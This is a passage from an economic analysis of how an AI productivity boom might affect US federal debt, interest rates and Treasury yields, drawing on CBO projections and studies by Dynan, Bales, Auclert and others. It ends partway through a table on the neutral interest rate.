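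Dynan and colleagues are skeptical of their own result. Three-quarters of the gain depends on noninterest spending shrinking relative to GDP. Retirees would become poorer relative to workers, and spending on roads, schools and defense would fall relative to private spending. Voters might see this as a cut in services, even if no program lost money. They warn that the budget improvement may prove "at least partly illusory" if Congress responds by spending more or cutting taxes.

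Historical data support the warning. US federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefits other than Social Security and the main health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades. Defense spending has shown no trend for three decades.

If all noninterest spending and revenue kept their baseline shares of GDP, the boom would lower the debt ratio by only about 7 points, to roughly 168 percent. This is an extreme case, because Congress would have to pass a law to give existing retirees a share of the growth. Under current law, their benefits rise only with prices. Discretionary programs are more likely to catch up, because Congress sets their budgets every year.

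Even the baseline depends on Congress departing from its past behavior. In its 2024 report, CBO projected that debt would reach 294 percent of GDP in 2054, instead of the baseline's 166 percent, if discretionary spending and revenue stayed at their 30-year average shares of GDP. Discretionary spending would then be 7.0 percent of GDP instead of the baseline average of 5.1 percent, and revenue would be 17.2 percent instead of 18.2 percent. The half-point boom would offset about a third of the 128-point difference in debt.

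Some spending would also catch up because public services would cost more. In *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis* (Pringle, 2026), Smetters argues that if incomes rise across the economy and Medicare and Medicaid don't raise their payments, doctors can earn more by treating private patients. The government then has to pay more for the same care. Dynan and colleagues make a similar point about public services in general, since agencies compete with private employers for staff.

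Smetters also points out that initial Social Security benefits rise with productivity, and concludes that even doubling AI's effect on productivity would barely change the program's balance. The benefit formula doesn't fully support that conclusion, because benefits stop following wages after people retire. Kung and Paron's estimates imply that Social Security spending would still lag GDP after 30 years. Smetters's argument about health care is stronger, and CBO partly accepts it by assuming that health spending per person keeps up with growth in the long run.

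Some voters might be content for public spending to fall behind incomes if they think benefits should guarantee a minimum standard of living rather than a share of rising incomes. An AI boom would probably also raise the value of many retirees' stocks. But past income growth has not made it easier to raise taxes or cut benefits. Dynan and colleagues note that the median American's inflation-adjusted income is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, yet few voters want higher taxes or lower benefits.

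### How much faster than GDP does revenue grow?

The KfW study by Bales is more optimistic, and its result depends much more on tax revenue. Its simulation starts from CBO's projections with the AI effect removed, which puts the debt ratio at 185 percent in 2056. Adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth lowers this to 161 percent, and adding 0.4 points lowers it to 139 percent. In the faster scenario, the primary deficit nearly disappears without tax increases or spending cuts.

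Bales estimates that 0.4 points of extra growth would lower the debt ratio by 46 points, more than the 39 points that Dynan and colleagues get from 0.5 points of extra growth. One reason is that Bales keeps the government's interest rate at 4.3 percent, whereas CBO would expect it to rise. He also assumes a revenue elasticity of 1.53, meaning that revenue rises by 1.53 percent when GDP rises by 1 percent.

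The table shows the effect of different elasticities if GDP were 16 percent higher in 2056. It starts from CBO's projection that revenue will be 18.8 percent of GDP that year.

| Revenue elasticity | Increase in revenue | Increase in revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | none |
| 1.05, implied by CBO's estimate | 17% | 0.14 points |
| 1.07 | 17% | 0.2 points |
| 1.53, used by Bales | 25% | 1.5 points |

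Bales takes the elasticity of 1.53 from research by Kung and Paron, but their summary of that research doesn't support it. They use 1.07, which they derive from CBO's figures, and mention 1.53 only once, in a warning about future tax cuts. The 1.07 figure is close to CBO's estimate and much better supported. By a rough calculation, using 1.07 in the KfW simulation would remove about 16 of the 46 points.

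The boom would still lower the debt ratio a great deal. With an elasticity of 1.07, Kung and Paron find that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth would stabilize the ratio near 124 percent, compared with the 172 percent CBO projects for 2055. Most of the benefit again comes from spending growing more slowly than GDP.

Bales also simulates a boom that lowers the government's interest rate to 3.1 percent. The debt ratio then reaches only 113 percent in 2056, but he calls this scenario extreme. He acknowledges that his model starts the productivity gains immediately, without the slow early phase common to new technologies. He also warns that Congress could remove much of the revenue gain by cutting tax rates or raising the bracket thresholds in line with wages.

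### What a boom would do within ten years

The gains are smaller over ten years, the period budget plans usually cover. Elmendorf and colleagues calculate that if TFP grew half a percentage point faster for a decade, the annual deficit would fall by 1.2 percent of GDP and the debt ratio by about 12 percentage points. About two-thirds of the fall in the ratio would occur because GDP would be 7 percent larger. The debt itself would be nearly $2 trillion, or about 4 percent, smaller.

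Penn Wharton's forecast of a modest AI gain implies a much smaller reduction in debt. Third Way analyzed the forecast using CBO's "rules of thumb," which estimate how changes in productivity, interest rates and other conditions affect the budget. It found that federal debt would be about $435 billion lower by 2035, or roughly 1 percent of that year's GDP. The main text of Third Way's analysis says the annual deficit would fall by 0.3 percentage points of GDP, while an endnote says 0.1. Scaling down the result from Elmendorf and colleagues supports the higher figure. Even with that larger reduction, the deficit would remain above 5 percent of GDP.

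The Budget Lab at Yale is more hopeful. Axios reports that in the lab's scenario of a boom with full employment, the 2035 deficit is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and the debt ratio stays near 100 percent. Third Way's account of the same research puts the deficit reduction at 1.6 points rather than 2.5. Neither figure includes the cost of supporting workers who lose their jobs.

Riedl estimates the effect of a boom twice as strong as the one in CBO's scenario and similar to the technology boom of 1995 to 2005. The extra $834 billion of revenue in 2036 would cover about a fifth of that year's deficit, which she projects to be $4.4 trillion. Her projection is higher than CBO's because she assumes Congress will extend expiring tax cuts and continue its current spending policies.

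### How much growth would stabilize the debt?

Estimates of the growth needed to bring US debt under control range from just over 2 percent to 6 percent a year. They differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about interest and spending, and because some show the growth needed to balance the budget rather than stabilize the debt ratio.

| Estimate | Real GDP growth needed | Goal and main assumption |
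|---|---|---|
| Elmendorf and colleagues | a little over 2% for 30 years | stable ratio; spending lags GDP; 2025 baseline |
| Steil and Schuster | 3% | stable ratio; smaller primary deficit |
| Patterson | 4% | stable ratio; today's primary deficit and average interest rate |
| Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill | 4.3% | balanced budget by 2035 |
| Wolfers | 6% | stable ratio; current debt and deficit |

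The economist Justin Wolfers gives the highest figure. In *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (2026), he says that the economy would have to grow by roughly 6 percent a year after inflation, and that a rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent would not be enough. The growth needed is roughly the real interest rate plus the primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP, so a 6 percent requirement implies a real interest rate of about 3.4 percent. That is close to the real rate on new ten-year bonds in October 2026, assuming inflation of 2 percent.

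The government still pays much less on its older bonds than current market rates, so slower growth would hold the debt ratio steady today. The total deficit, including interest, is 5.8 percent of GDP in 2026, and debt is 101 percent of GDP. Nominal growth of about 5.7 percent would therefore keep the ratio stable. With inflation at 2 percent, that means real growth of 3.7 percent, near Patterson's 4 percent. If market rates stayed where they are, the required growth rate would rise toward 6 percent as the government replaced its old bonds.

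Both calculations assume that the primary deficit stays the same share of GDP. In budget models, that share shrinks as the economy grows, which is why Elmendorf and colleagues could stabilize the debt ratio in the 2025 projection with so little extra growth. Their result therefore depends on spending restraint as well as growth. Congress would exercise that restraint without voting for cuts, by leaving benefit formulas alone and letting other programs grow more slowly than the economy.

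Deliberate cuts reduce the growth requirement in the same way. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a research group, calculated that without cuts the economy would have to grow by 4.31 percent a year to eliminate the deficit by 2035. Slowing the annual growth of mandatory spending, mostly Social Security and health programs, by 2 percent would lower the requirement to 3.06 percent. An immediate 20 percent cut in mandatory spending would lower it to 2.70 percent.

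Eliminating the deficit is a more ambitious goal than stabilizing the debt ratio, because without a deficit the ratio would fall every year as GDP grew. But the Fiscal Lab's calculation leaves out the 2025 tax and spending law, which the foundation expects to add $4.1 trillion to the debt by 2036. Riedl more recently estimated that balancing the budget would require labor productivity to grow about 5.5 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the baseline.

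Some advocates of growth predict a much larger drop in the debt ratio. Larry Kudlow, a television host and former White House economic adviser, has argued that growth of 3.5 percent a year would reduce the ratio to about zero over a few decades, according to *They Say America’s Debt Crisis Is Unsolvable. One Chart Proves They’re Lying*, an article on the commentator Liz Peek's website. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *Faster growth is the key to tackling America’s debt crisis* (2026) proposes the same growth rate, which was the US average from 1947 to 2000.

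The debt equation shows what Kudlow's result would require. The table gives rough estimates of the debt ratio in 2056 if growth were 1.7 points a year above CBO's baseline and revenue were the same share of GDP as CBO projects. In the right-hand column, interest rates on new bonds also rise by 1.7 points, so the average rate on the debt rises gradually as new bonds replace maturing ones.

| Noninterest spending | Interest rates stay at baseline | Interest rates rise as much as growth |
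|---|---|---|
| Stays at CBO's projected amount after inflation | about 0% | about 25% |
| Keeps its projected share of GDP | about 120% | about 165% |

Kudlow's arithmetic works only if the government spends none of the gains from three decades of rapid growth and interest rates don't rise. Noninterest spending would then fall to less than 13 percent of GDP in 2056, compared with 21 percent in CBO's projection. If spending kept pace with GDP instead, the debt ratio would be above today's level even with unchanged interest rates. In this calculation, spending decisions change the ratio by 120 to 140 percentage points, while interest rates change it by 25 to 45 points.

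## Would faster growth raise the interest rate governments pay?

Faster growth would probably raise the real interest rate on government debt, perhaps by about as much as the growth rate rises. If so, the gap between the two rates would hardly change, and a boom would help mainly by improving the primary balance. But estimates vary widely, and some economists expect government bond yields to fall.

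### Why expected growth makes people save less

Suppose a household is deciding whether to save one more dollar this year and spend it, with interest, next year. It has two reasons to prefer spending now. It is impatient, and if it expects to be richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to it then.

Economists usually assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ C^γ, where C is consumption. The number γ (gamma) measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption. If γ is 1, a person who becomes 3 percent richer values an extra dollar about 3 percent less. If γ is 2, she values it about 6 percent less. With impatience written as ρ (rho), the household is content with its saving when:

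1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (next year's consumption ÷ this year's consumption) ^ γ

For small growth rates, this is approximately:

r = ρ + γ × growth of consumption per person

Economists call this link between growth and interest rates the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If the interest rate were lower than the rule implies, people would try to borrow against their future income, which would push the rate up. Only growth per person counts, because a larger population doesn't make anyone richer. AI would raise output per person, so the growth it causes would have its full effect on the interest rate.

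The table shows the effect of growth rising from 2 to 3 percent. The calculations use an impatience rate of 1 percent and a constant population, so that GDP and consumption per person grow at the same rate.

| γ | r when growth is 2% | r when growth is 3% | Interest-growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.5% | falls from 0 to −0.5 points |
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% | stays at 1 point |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.0% | widens from 3 to 4 points |

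Under the Ramsey rule, each extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by γ points. Many models use a γ of 1, but Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, use 3, in line with research on people who own financial assets. At that value, the interest rate would rise by three times as much as growth, so a boom would make existing debt harder to sustain.

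But with γ at 3, the rule also predicts interest rates that are far too high. US productivity grows by about 1.8 percent a year. If consumption per person grew as fast, the rule would imply a real rate of at least 5.4 percent, but Auclert and colleagues put the real rate on safe US government bonds in 2024 at 1.2 percent. The rule leaves out several reasons for saving, including retirement and fear of losing a job, and it treats all assets as equally safe.

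### When higher rates cancel the benefit of growth

The country in the first worked example owes 100 percent of GDP, runs a primary deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP, pays 2 percent interest, and grows 2 percent a year. Its debt ratio reaches 175 percent after 30 years. If growth and the interest rate both rise to 3 percent, the ratio still reaches 175 percent, because old debt and GDP still grow at the same pace.

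The government would gain for a few years while it was still paying lower rates on older bonds. Bales assumes that the average rate on US debt takes about six years to catch up with market rates. If the average rate rose in equal yearly steps, the debt ratio would end up about 2.5 percentage points lower than without the boom. Once the average rate had caught up, faster growth would no longer slow the rise in the ratio.

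This result holds only if the primary balance stays the same share of GDP. Under current US law, faster growth would improve the balance relative to GDP. That is why the half-point increase in growth studied by Dynan and colleagues can lower the debt ratio by 39 percentage points even though interest rates rise about as much as growth.

### Interest rates as the price of assets

Auclert and colleagues presented a fuller account of interest rates at the 2025 Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers. They study the neutral interest rate, or r-star, which is the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. In their model, it is the rate at which the amount of assets people want to hold equals the amount that exists.

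The supply of US assets was worth 637 percent of GDP in 2024. Government debt made up 96 percentage points of that, and physical capital, such as buildings and machines, made up 237. The remaining 305 points were the value that investors placed on future profits and rents. Demand comes from foreigners and from households that buy assets to save for retirement and other purposes. When supply grows faster than demand, asset prices fall and investors earn a higher return, and the reverse happens when demand grows faster.

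Faster growth would affect both sides of this market. On the supply side, it would make companies more valuable, because their future profits would be larger. The model uses a standard formula:

value of profits ÷ GDP = after-tax profits as a share of GDP ÷ (return on private assets − growth rate)

After-tax profits of this kind were about 7.6 percent of GDP in 2024, the return on private assets was 4.6 percent, and growth was 2.1 percent. Dividing the profits by the 2.5-point gap between the return and growth gives them a value of about 300 percent of GDP. If growth rose to 3.1 percent and the return stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 1.5 points and the value would rise to about 500 percent. Investors would not want to hold that much additional wealth at the old return, so the return would have to rise.

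Faster growth would reduce households' demand for assets relative to GDP, because it would make young workers richer relative to retirees, and young people own few assets compared with their incomes. Auclert and colleagues estimate that one extra percentage point of productivity growth would eventually reduce the wealth households want to hold, relative to GDP, by about 13 percent.

Productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1950 to 1.8 percent in 2024. In the model, this slowdown lowered the interest rate by 1.25 percentage points. If faster growth had an equal and opposite effect, one extra point of growth would raise the rate by about 1.25 points and slightly widen the interest-growth gap. This estimate is rough because changes in growth take decades to work through the population.

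In their introduction, Auclert and colleagues call faster productivity growth a net fiscal benefit because it would reduce the net cost of carrying debt and make old-age benefits cheaper relative to GDP. Later, however, they warn that if productivity growth rose to 3 percent a year, possibly because of AI, it could worsen public finances by pushing up interest rates. Their historical estimate supports the warning about interest rates, but cheaper benefits could still leave the government better off overall.

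### What AI would do to supply and demand

An AI boom would change more than the growth rate. The table shows how much several forces changed the US interest rate between 1950 and 2024, according to Auclert and colleagues, and how AI might affect each.

| Force | Effect on the interest rate, 1950–2024 | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slower productivity growth | −1.25 points | Raises rates by speeding growth up again |
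| Higher profits and rents | +1.22 points | Raises rates if company profits grow faster than GDP |
| Smaller labor share | +0.36 points | Raises rates if workers have less income to save |
| Greater income inequality | −0.92 points | Lowers rates if more income goes to people who save heavily |
| Foreign purchases of US assets | −0.71 points | Lowers rates if foreigners invest in American AI |

Silicon Continent, an economics newsletter, expects the forces pushing interest rates up to outweigh those pushing them down, citing higher profits, less saving by younger workers, and the huge investment AI needs. Bales reports that five large US technology companies plan to invest about $650 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Technology companies had borrowed $250 billion by early June, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

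In the long run, higher company valuations would probably raise the interest rate more than the data centers would. In the model of Auclert and colleagues, additional assets worth 1 percent of GDP raise the rate by 0.0057 percentage points. New chips and power plants worth 20 percent of GDP would therefore add about 0.1 points, while a rise in company valuations of 200 percent of GDP, reflecting a higher value of future profits, would add about 1.1 points.

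Silicon Continent treats saving by the rich as a minor offset to higher interest rates. The historical estimates suggest a larger role, since inequality lowered the rate three-quarters as much as slower productivity growth did. Auclert and colleagues find that a person with 10 percent more lifetime income than another typically has 16 percent more wealth. If AI concentrated income among top earners, they could buy many of the new assets with their savings. But if the extra income came from higher company profits, those companies would also become more valuable, which would push the interest rate up.

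Dynan and colleagues think foreign capital could also hold rates down. This effect would be weaker if AI raised growth everywhere, because other countries would have more uses for their savings at home.

Population aging would lower interest rates whether or not AI raises growth, because older people own more assets. Auclert and colleagues project that rising demand for assets, mostly from aging, would reduce the interest rate by about 1.2 percentage points by 2100 if the supply of assets stayed the same. One extra percentage point of growth from AI would roughly cancel that decline. Rachel (2025) studies many of the same forces with a simpler model, and Auclert and colleagues call the two sets of results broadly consistent.

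### Why government bonds and private assets could pay different returns

The interest rate in the debt equation is the rate the government pays, which is usually much lower than the return investors earn on companies and property. In 2024 the real return was 1.2 percent on safe government bonds and 4.6 percent on private assets. Investors accept less from the government because its bonds are safer and easier to sell.

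The return on private assets and the real interest rate on government debt can move in opposite directions. Between 1950 and 2024, the return on private assets fell from 7.3 to 4.6 percent, while the government's real rate rose from zero to 1.2 percent. The government's rate started low partly because the Federal Reserve was still holding down Treasury yields in 1950. Even so, the rate did not fall over the period, although economic growth slowed by almost two percentage points.

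AI could widen the gap between the return on private investment and the return on government bonds. Some AI companies might earn very high profits, but investors wouldn't know in advance which ones. Workers who feared losing their jobs might also want to keep more of their savings in safe bonds. Higher returns on AI investments would then raise the government's interest rate by less.

The difference could also shrink. As governments borrow more, investors have less reason to pay extra for safe bonds. Lustig (2026) argues that the premium investors pay for the safety of US Treasuries has already eroded. Part of this premium, the convenience yield, reflects how easily investors can sell Treasuries or use them as collateral. The convenience yield typically lowers the government's interest rate by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, according to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*.

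Government bonds make up about 11 percent of assets in the model's average. If growth rises by one point and the average return on all assets rises by 1.25 points, as the historical estimate suggests, a half-point change in the difference would be enough to determine whether the boom narrowed the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate.

| Difference between private and government returns | Rise in the government's interest rate | Change in the interest-growth gap |
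|---|---|---|
| Widens by half a point | 0.8 points | −0.2 points |
| Stays the same | 1.25 points | +0.25 points |
| Narrows by half a point | 1.7 points | +0.7 points |

The main model keeps the difference fixed, which makes government borrowing look cheap. Dynan notes in *Discussion of “The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand”* that increasing the debt ratio from 100 to 200 percent raises the government's interest rate by only half a percentage point in that model. Central estimates from other research imply 2 to 3 points. Auclert and colleagues also tested a version in which the difference shrinks as debt grows. In that version, the interest rate responded more strongly to debt and rose steeply at high debt levels.

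### Could government bond yields fall instead?

Kung and Paron, in research with Hanno Lustig, argue that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields. A bond pays fixed amounts, so its owner doesn't share in economic growth. But the government ultimately pays bondholders out of future primary surpluses. If growth makes those surpluses larger, investors have less reason to fear that inflation or default will reduce the value of the payments they receive, and they may accept a lower yield.

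The study values US debt by adding up projected primary surpluses, discounted at Treasury yields plus a risk premium of 2.6 percentage points. An extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth raises the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. If markets fully priced this in, nominal yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, although another passage in the researchers' summary implies a fall of 1.01 points.

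This argument is consistent with the Ramsey rule, because Kung and Paron assume that the underlying real interest rate rises one for one with productivity growth in the long run. That assumption cuts the gain from $2.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion, but they expect other parts of the yield to fall by more than the real rate rises. Of the 1.01 points, 0.39 would come from lower expected inflation, 0.44 from a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, and 0.17 from a higher convenience yield. Lower inflation would do little to lower the debt ratio in the long run, because it would also slow the growth of nominal GDP.

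The predicted fall in yields is implausibly large for a bigger boom. Half a point of extra growth raises the value of the debt by $6.5 trillion, five times as much as in the smaller boom. If yields also fell five times as much, they would drop by about 3.5 points, well over half the current ten-year yield.

The result also depends on budget surpluses far in the future. Projected primary balances over the next 30 years have a present value of minus $12.5 trillion, so all of the debt's value comes from surpluses after 2055. The researchers set the size of those surpluses to match the debt's current market price and don't try to show that investors are right to expect them.

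Lustig's earlier research gives further reason for doubt. Jiang, Lustig and colleagues (2019) found in *The U.S. Public Debt Valuation Puzzle* that the market value of US debt exceeded the present value of expected surpluses by more than a year's GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh, Xiaolan and colleagues found in *What Drives Variation in the U.S. Debt/Output Ratio?* that Treasury values respond surprisingly little to economic fundamentals. If investors have given surpluses so little weight in the past, better surpluses might not move yields much.

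Bales's most optimistic simulation assumes that yields fall by 0.3 points for each 0.1 points of extra productivity growth. He bases this on a finding that yields rise by 0.31 points when the expected debt ratio unexpectedly rises by 1 percent. That rise in yields is at least ten times as large as the rule of thumb that SIEPR cites would imply.

The argument is more convincing if it claims only that lower debt would hold interest rates down somewhat. If a boom left the debt ratio 39 percentage points lower, SIEPR's rule of thumb implies that the government's interest rate would be 0.4 to 1.2 points lower than with the same growth and more debt. But CBO's projections suggest that the direct upward effect of growth on rates is stronger. In its 2024 scenario with slower productivity growth, debt was 45 points higher than in the baseline, yet interest rates were half a point lower, according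 to American Action Forum.

Bales reports that Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, expects AI to hold down inflation by raising productivity, which would allow the Fed to cut rates. The Fed can hold short-term rates down for a time. But if AI also raised the neutral rate, keeping rates low would eventually overheat the economy, and inflation was already 4.2 percent in May 2026.

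### How closely have interest rates followed growth?

CBO's baseline already reflects its rule that when TFP growth increases, interest rates rise by roughly the same amount. CBO (2026) expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because it expects productivity to grow faster than it did then. Angelo (2026) reports in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* that the Budget Lab at Yale also finds that faster productivity growth has historically brought higher rates.

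Other historical evidence is weaker. Bales cites a 2019 study by Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West that found only a loose connection between productivity growth and safe real interest rates in the United States. Aging, inflation, wars and changes in financial regulation all affected rates over the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of growth in historical data.

Estimates also differ between models, largely because of different assumptions about what workers expect. Auclert and colleagues assume that faster growth makes each generation richer than the last but doesn't change how pay rises over a career, so workers save the same share of their income as before. In many other models, growth raises everyone's pay year after year. Workers who expect those raises save less now, so interest rates rise more. In three earlier studies that Auclert and colleagues compare with their own,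 the productivity slowdown lowered rates by 1.44 to 1.9 percentage points.

Under the second assumption, Auclert and colleagues calculate that one extra point of growth could raise interest rates by as much as 3.33 points in their own model. They doubt this figure because interest rates have not generally risen far above growth rates in countries that started growing faster. Those countries also haven't borrowed heavily from abroad, as they would have if their people had spent future income in advance. AI might fit the second assumption better than past growth did, since it could raise the pay of workers of all ages at once. But workers would have to expect those raises, and many fear that AI will take their jobs.

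The table shows how much these estimates matter for the half-point boom that Dynan and colleagues studied. It scales up their finding that higher interest rates cancel 12 points of the reduction in debt.

| Assumption | Change in the interest rate per extra point of growth | Fall in the US debt ratio by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Bales's extreme case | −3 points | about 85 points |
| Rates don't respond | none | 51 points |
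| CBO's rule | about +1 point | 39 points |
| Auclert and colleagues, historical estimate | about +1.25 points | about 36 points |
| Auclert and colleagues, highest estimate | +3.33 points | about 10 points or less |

For most plausible responses, the boom still lowers the debt ratio substantially, provided that spending lags behind GDP as current law implies.

Interest rates could also rise before growth does. Companies are already borrowing to build data centers, and Dynan and colleagues note that people whose stocks have gone up in anticipation of AI may spend more. Suppose market rates rose by one percentage point five years before growth did, in a country with debt of 100 percent of GDP. With the six-year adjustment described earlier, the extra interest would add about 2.5 percentage points to the debt ratio before the boom began.

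## What do bond markets show so far?

If investors expected an AI boom, long-term interest rates should already be higher, because a thirty-year bond sold today will still be paying interest when the boom arrives. US yields have risen substantially since 2022, but much of the rise came too early for AI to explain it, and yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

### Yields and growth since 2022

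The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.08 percent on December 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

| Date | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | about 1.6% |
| October 2023 | about 5.0% |
| End of 2024 | about 4.5% |
| End of 2025 | 4.1% |
| February 27, 2026 | 4.0% |
| Late September 2026 | 5.2% |
| December 2, 2026 | 5.1% |

The 10-year Treasury yield fell by about 0.4 percentage points during 2025 as the Federal Reserve cut rates, according to CME Group's *10 year treasury note futures traded lower as yields ended year* (2025). ConvexTrade's *10Y Treasury Yield in 2026* puts the low for the first half of 2026 at 3.97 percent on February 27, the day before the US-Israeli war on Iran began. Ma (2026) reports in *The US economy is stuck on a hamster wheel* that the yield had risen more than one percentage point by late September.

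Some of this increase compensates investors for inflation. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, give a better measure of the real interest rate. The ten-year TIPS yield began 2022 near minus 1 percent and reached about 2.5 percent in October 2023. Daily averages in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026) imply that the ordinary ten-year yield rose by about 2.2 percentage points between January 2020 and September 2025 and the TIPS yield by about 1.6 points, so most of the increase over that period was in the real rate. If investors now expect inflation of 2 to 2.5 percent over the next decade, a 5.08 percent yield implies a real rate of 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

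Growth has not risen to match bond yields. In September 2026, Ma put real growth at around 2 percent and nominal growth well above 6 percent. Nominal growth exceeded the ten-year yield only because inflation was high, and the government keeps paying a ten-year bond's fixed rate long after a burst of inflation has passed. Ma quotes a warning that medium-term nominal growth is closer to 4 percent, about a point below the rate on new bonds.

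### The case for reading AI forecasts in interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real rates should rise if investors expect AI either to transform growth or to cause human extinction. The growth effect follows from the Ramsey rule, under which people who expect to be much richer save less. The extinction effect arises because people who doubt they will live to use their savings would rather spend the money now.

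The table uses the Ramsey rule to estimate roughly how much each prospect would add to the real rate on a thirty-year bond, if growth would otherwise stay at 2 percent. The calculation uses an impatience rate of 1 percent and a γ of 1.

| Probability investors assign | Growth jumps to 10% after ten years | Extinction after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.6 points | +0.7 points |
| 50% | +1.7 points | +2.3 points |
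| 80% | +3.4 points | +5.4 points |

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The calculation above suggests a weaker version of the first conclusion. Rates would probably be higher if investors thought transformative AI was more likely than not, but a one-in-five chance would add only about half a percentage point, which other influences on bond prices could easily hide.

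The argument also needs evidence that growth expectations move real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that a 2026 version of the research by Chow and colleagues finds a positive link across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies found a weak or negative link, but they used short-term rates or other measures of expected inflation. The newer result supports the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence of the effect's size at 10 percent growth, which is far outside the range of forecasts for rich countries.

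One objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth is not a single thing. If growth only meant more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less to a richer person. But if AI led to an expensive treatment that added ten healthy years to life, people might want to save for it even if they expected to be much richer. Andrews and Farboodi report that Chow and colleagues acknowledge that models with a growing variety of goods can combine faster growth with flat or falling real rates.

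Models that include inequality or uncertainty also give very different answers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), AI takes over all human work, and households gain control of it in proportion to the capital they own when it arrives. They therefore compete to own capital before then and will lend only at a high rate. One-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent before AI has transformed anything, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

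Maresca's next model reached the opposite result. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. The households whose saving determines bond prices may become poorer, so they want more safe assets. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter's model of AI investment gives a result in between. According to Windfall Trust's summary, average growth rises from 2 to 7 percent, but the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point because people save more when they are unsure whether the boom will come.

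Because these predictions differ so much, a low bond yield can't show that investors dismiss transformative AI. A government's interest costs also wouldn't necessarily rise with growth as the Ramsey rule suggests.

### What happened when companies released new models

A more direct test is to see how yields move when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in Treasury and TIPS yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and again with 30 days on either side. The windows start before the release because news of a model often leaks and some outside experts test it early.

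Long-term yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. To check whether this was luck, the researchers repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that changes as large as those in the 15-day windows would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The figure for the 30-day windows was 13 percent, which is too high to rule out luck.

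The researchers then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where users forecast when general AI will arrive. The median forecast moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only in the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, but if there were a simple link between AI progress and interest rates, yields should also have risen in the second group, and they did not.

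The choice of companies may matter too. All the models in the main sample were closed, meaning outsiders could not download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that long-term yields fall after closed releases but rise after open ones, so the overall effect of AI news could be small.

The negative sign is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts for good news about growth. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations, which have different consequences for public debt.

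Yields may have fallen because investors became less optimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction. If the growth explanation is right and γ is 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points, which is most of normal US growth per person. Slower growth would then cancel about half of the benefit governments get from lower yields. But it is hard to believe that investors became so pessimistic because AI was improving faster than forecasters had expected.

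AI news might also lower bond yields by making stock owners richer, since wealthy people save a large share of any gain and put some of it into bonds. This would be the best outcome for a finance ministry, because yields would fall while growth rose. Maresca's second model has a similar pattern. However, neither the S&P 500 nor the stock price of the chipmaker Nvidia moved unusually around most of the releases, which weakens any explanation that begins with stock market gains.

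The remaining explanation is Kung, Lustig and Paron's argument that growth would improve the government's budget and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation. But that price doesn't capture the risk of inflation, and there was some sign that investors lowered their long-term inflation expectations when AI progress was faster than forecast. If the explanation is correct, bond prices already include part of the fiscal benefit of AI, and yields would rise again if Congress spent that benefit.

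The asset manager PIMCO estimates in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that about half of the fall in long-term yields came from a smaller term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds. The figures in Christensen and Rudebusch similarly imply that a little under half of the fall in comparable TIPS yields reflected lower expected short-term rates, and that the rest came from changes in premiums.

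### Why the neutral rate has risen

Christensen and Rudebusch asked whether AI or fiscal news could explain why the neutral interest rate has risen since 2020. They used four models to estimate the neutral rate daily from bond prices, defining it as the average real short-term rate investors expect five to ten years ahead. They then added up the changes in these estimates over three-day windows around 52 budget events, 26 AI releases and the Fed's policy meetings. The table shows the results averaged across the four models, covering the period from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

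| Period counted | Change in the neutral rate |
|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 points |
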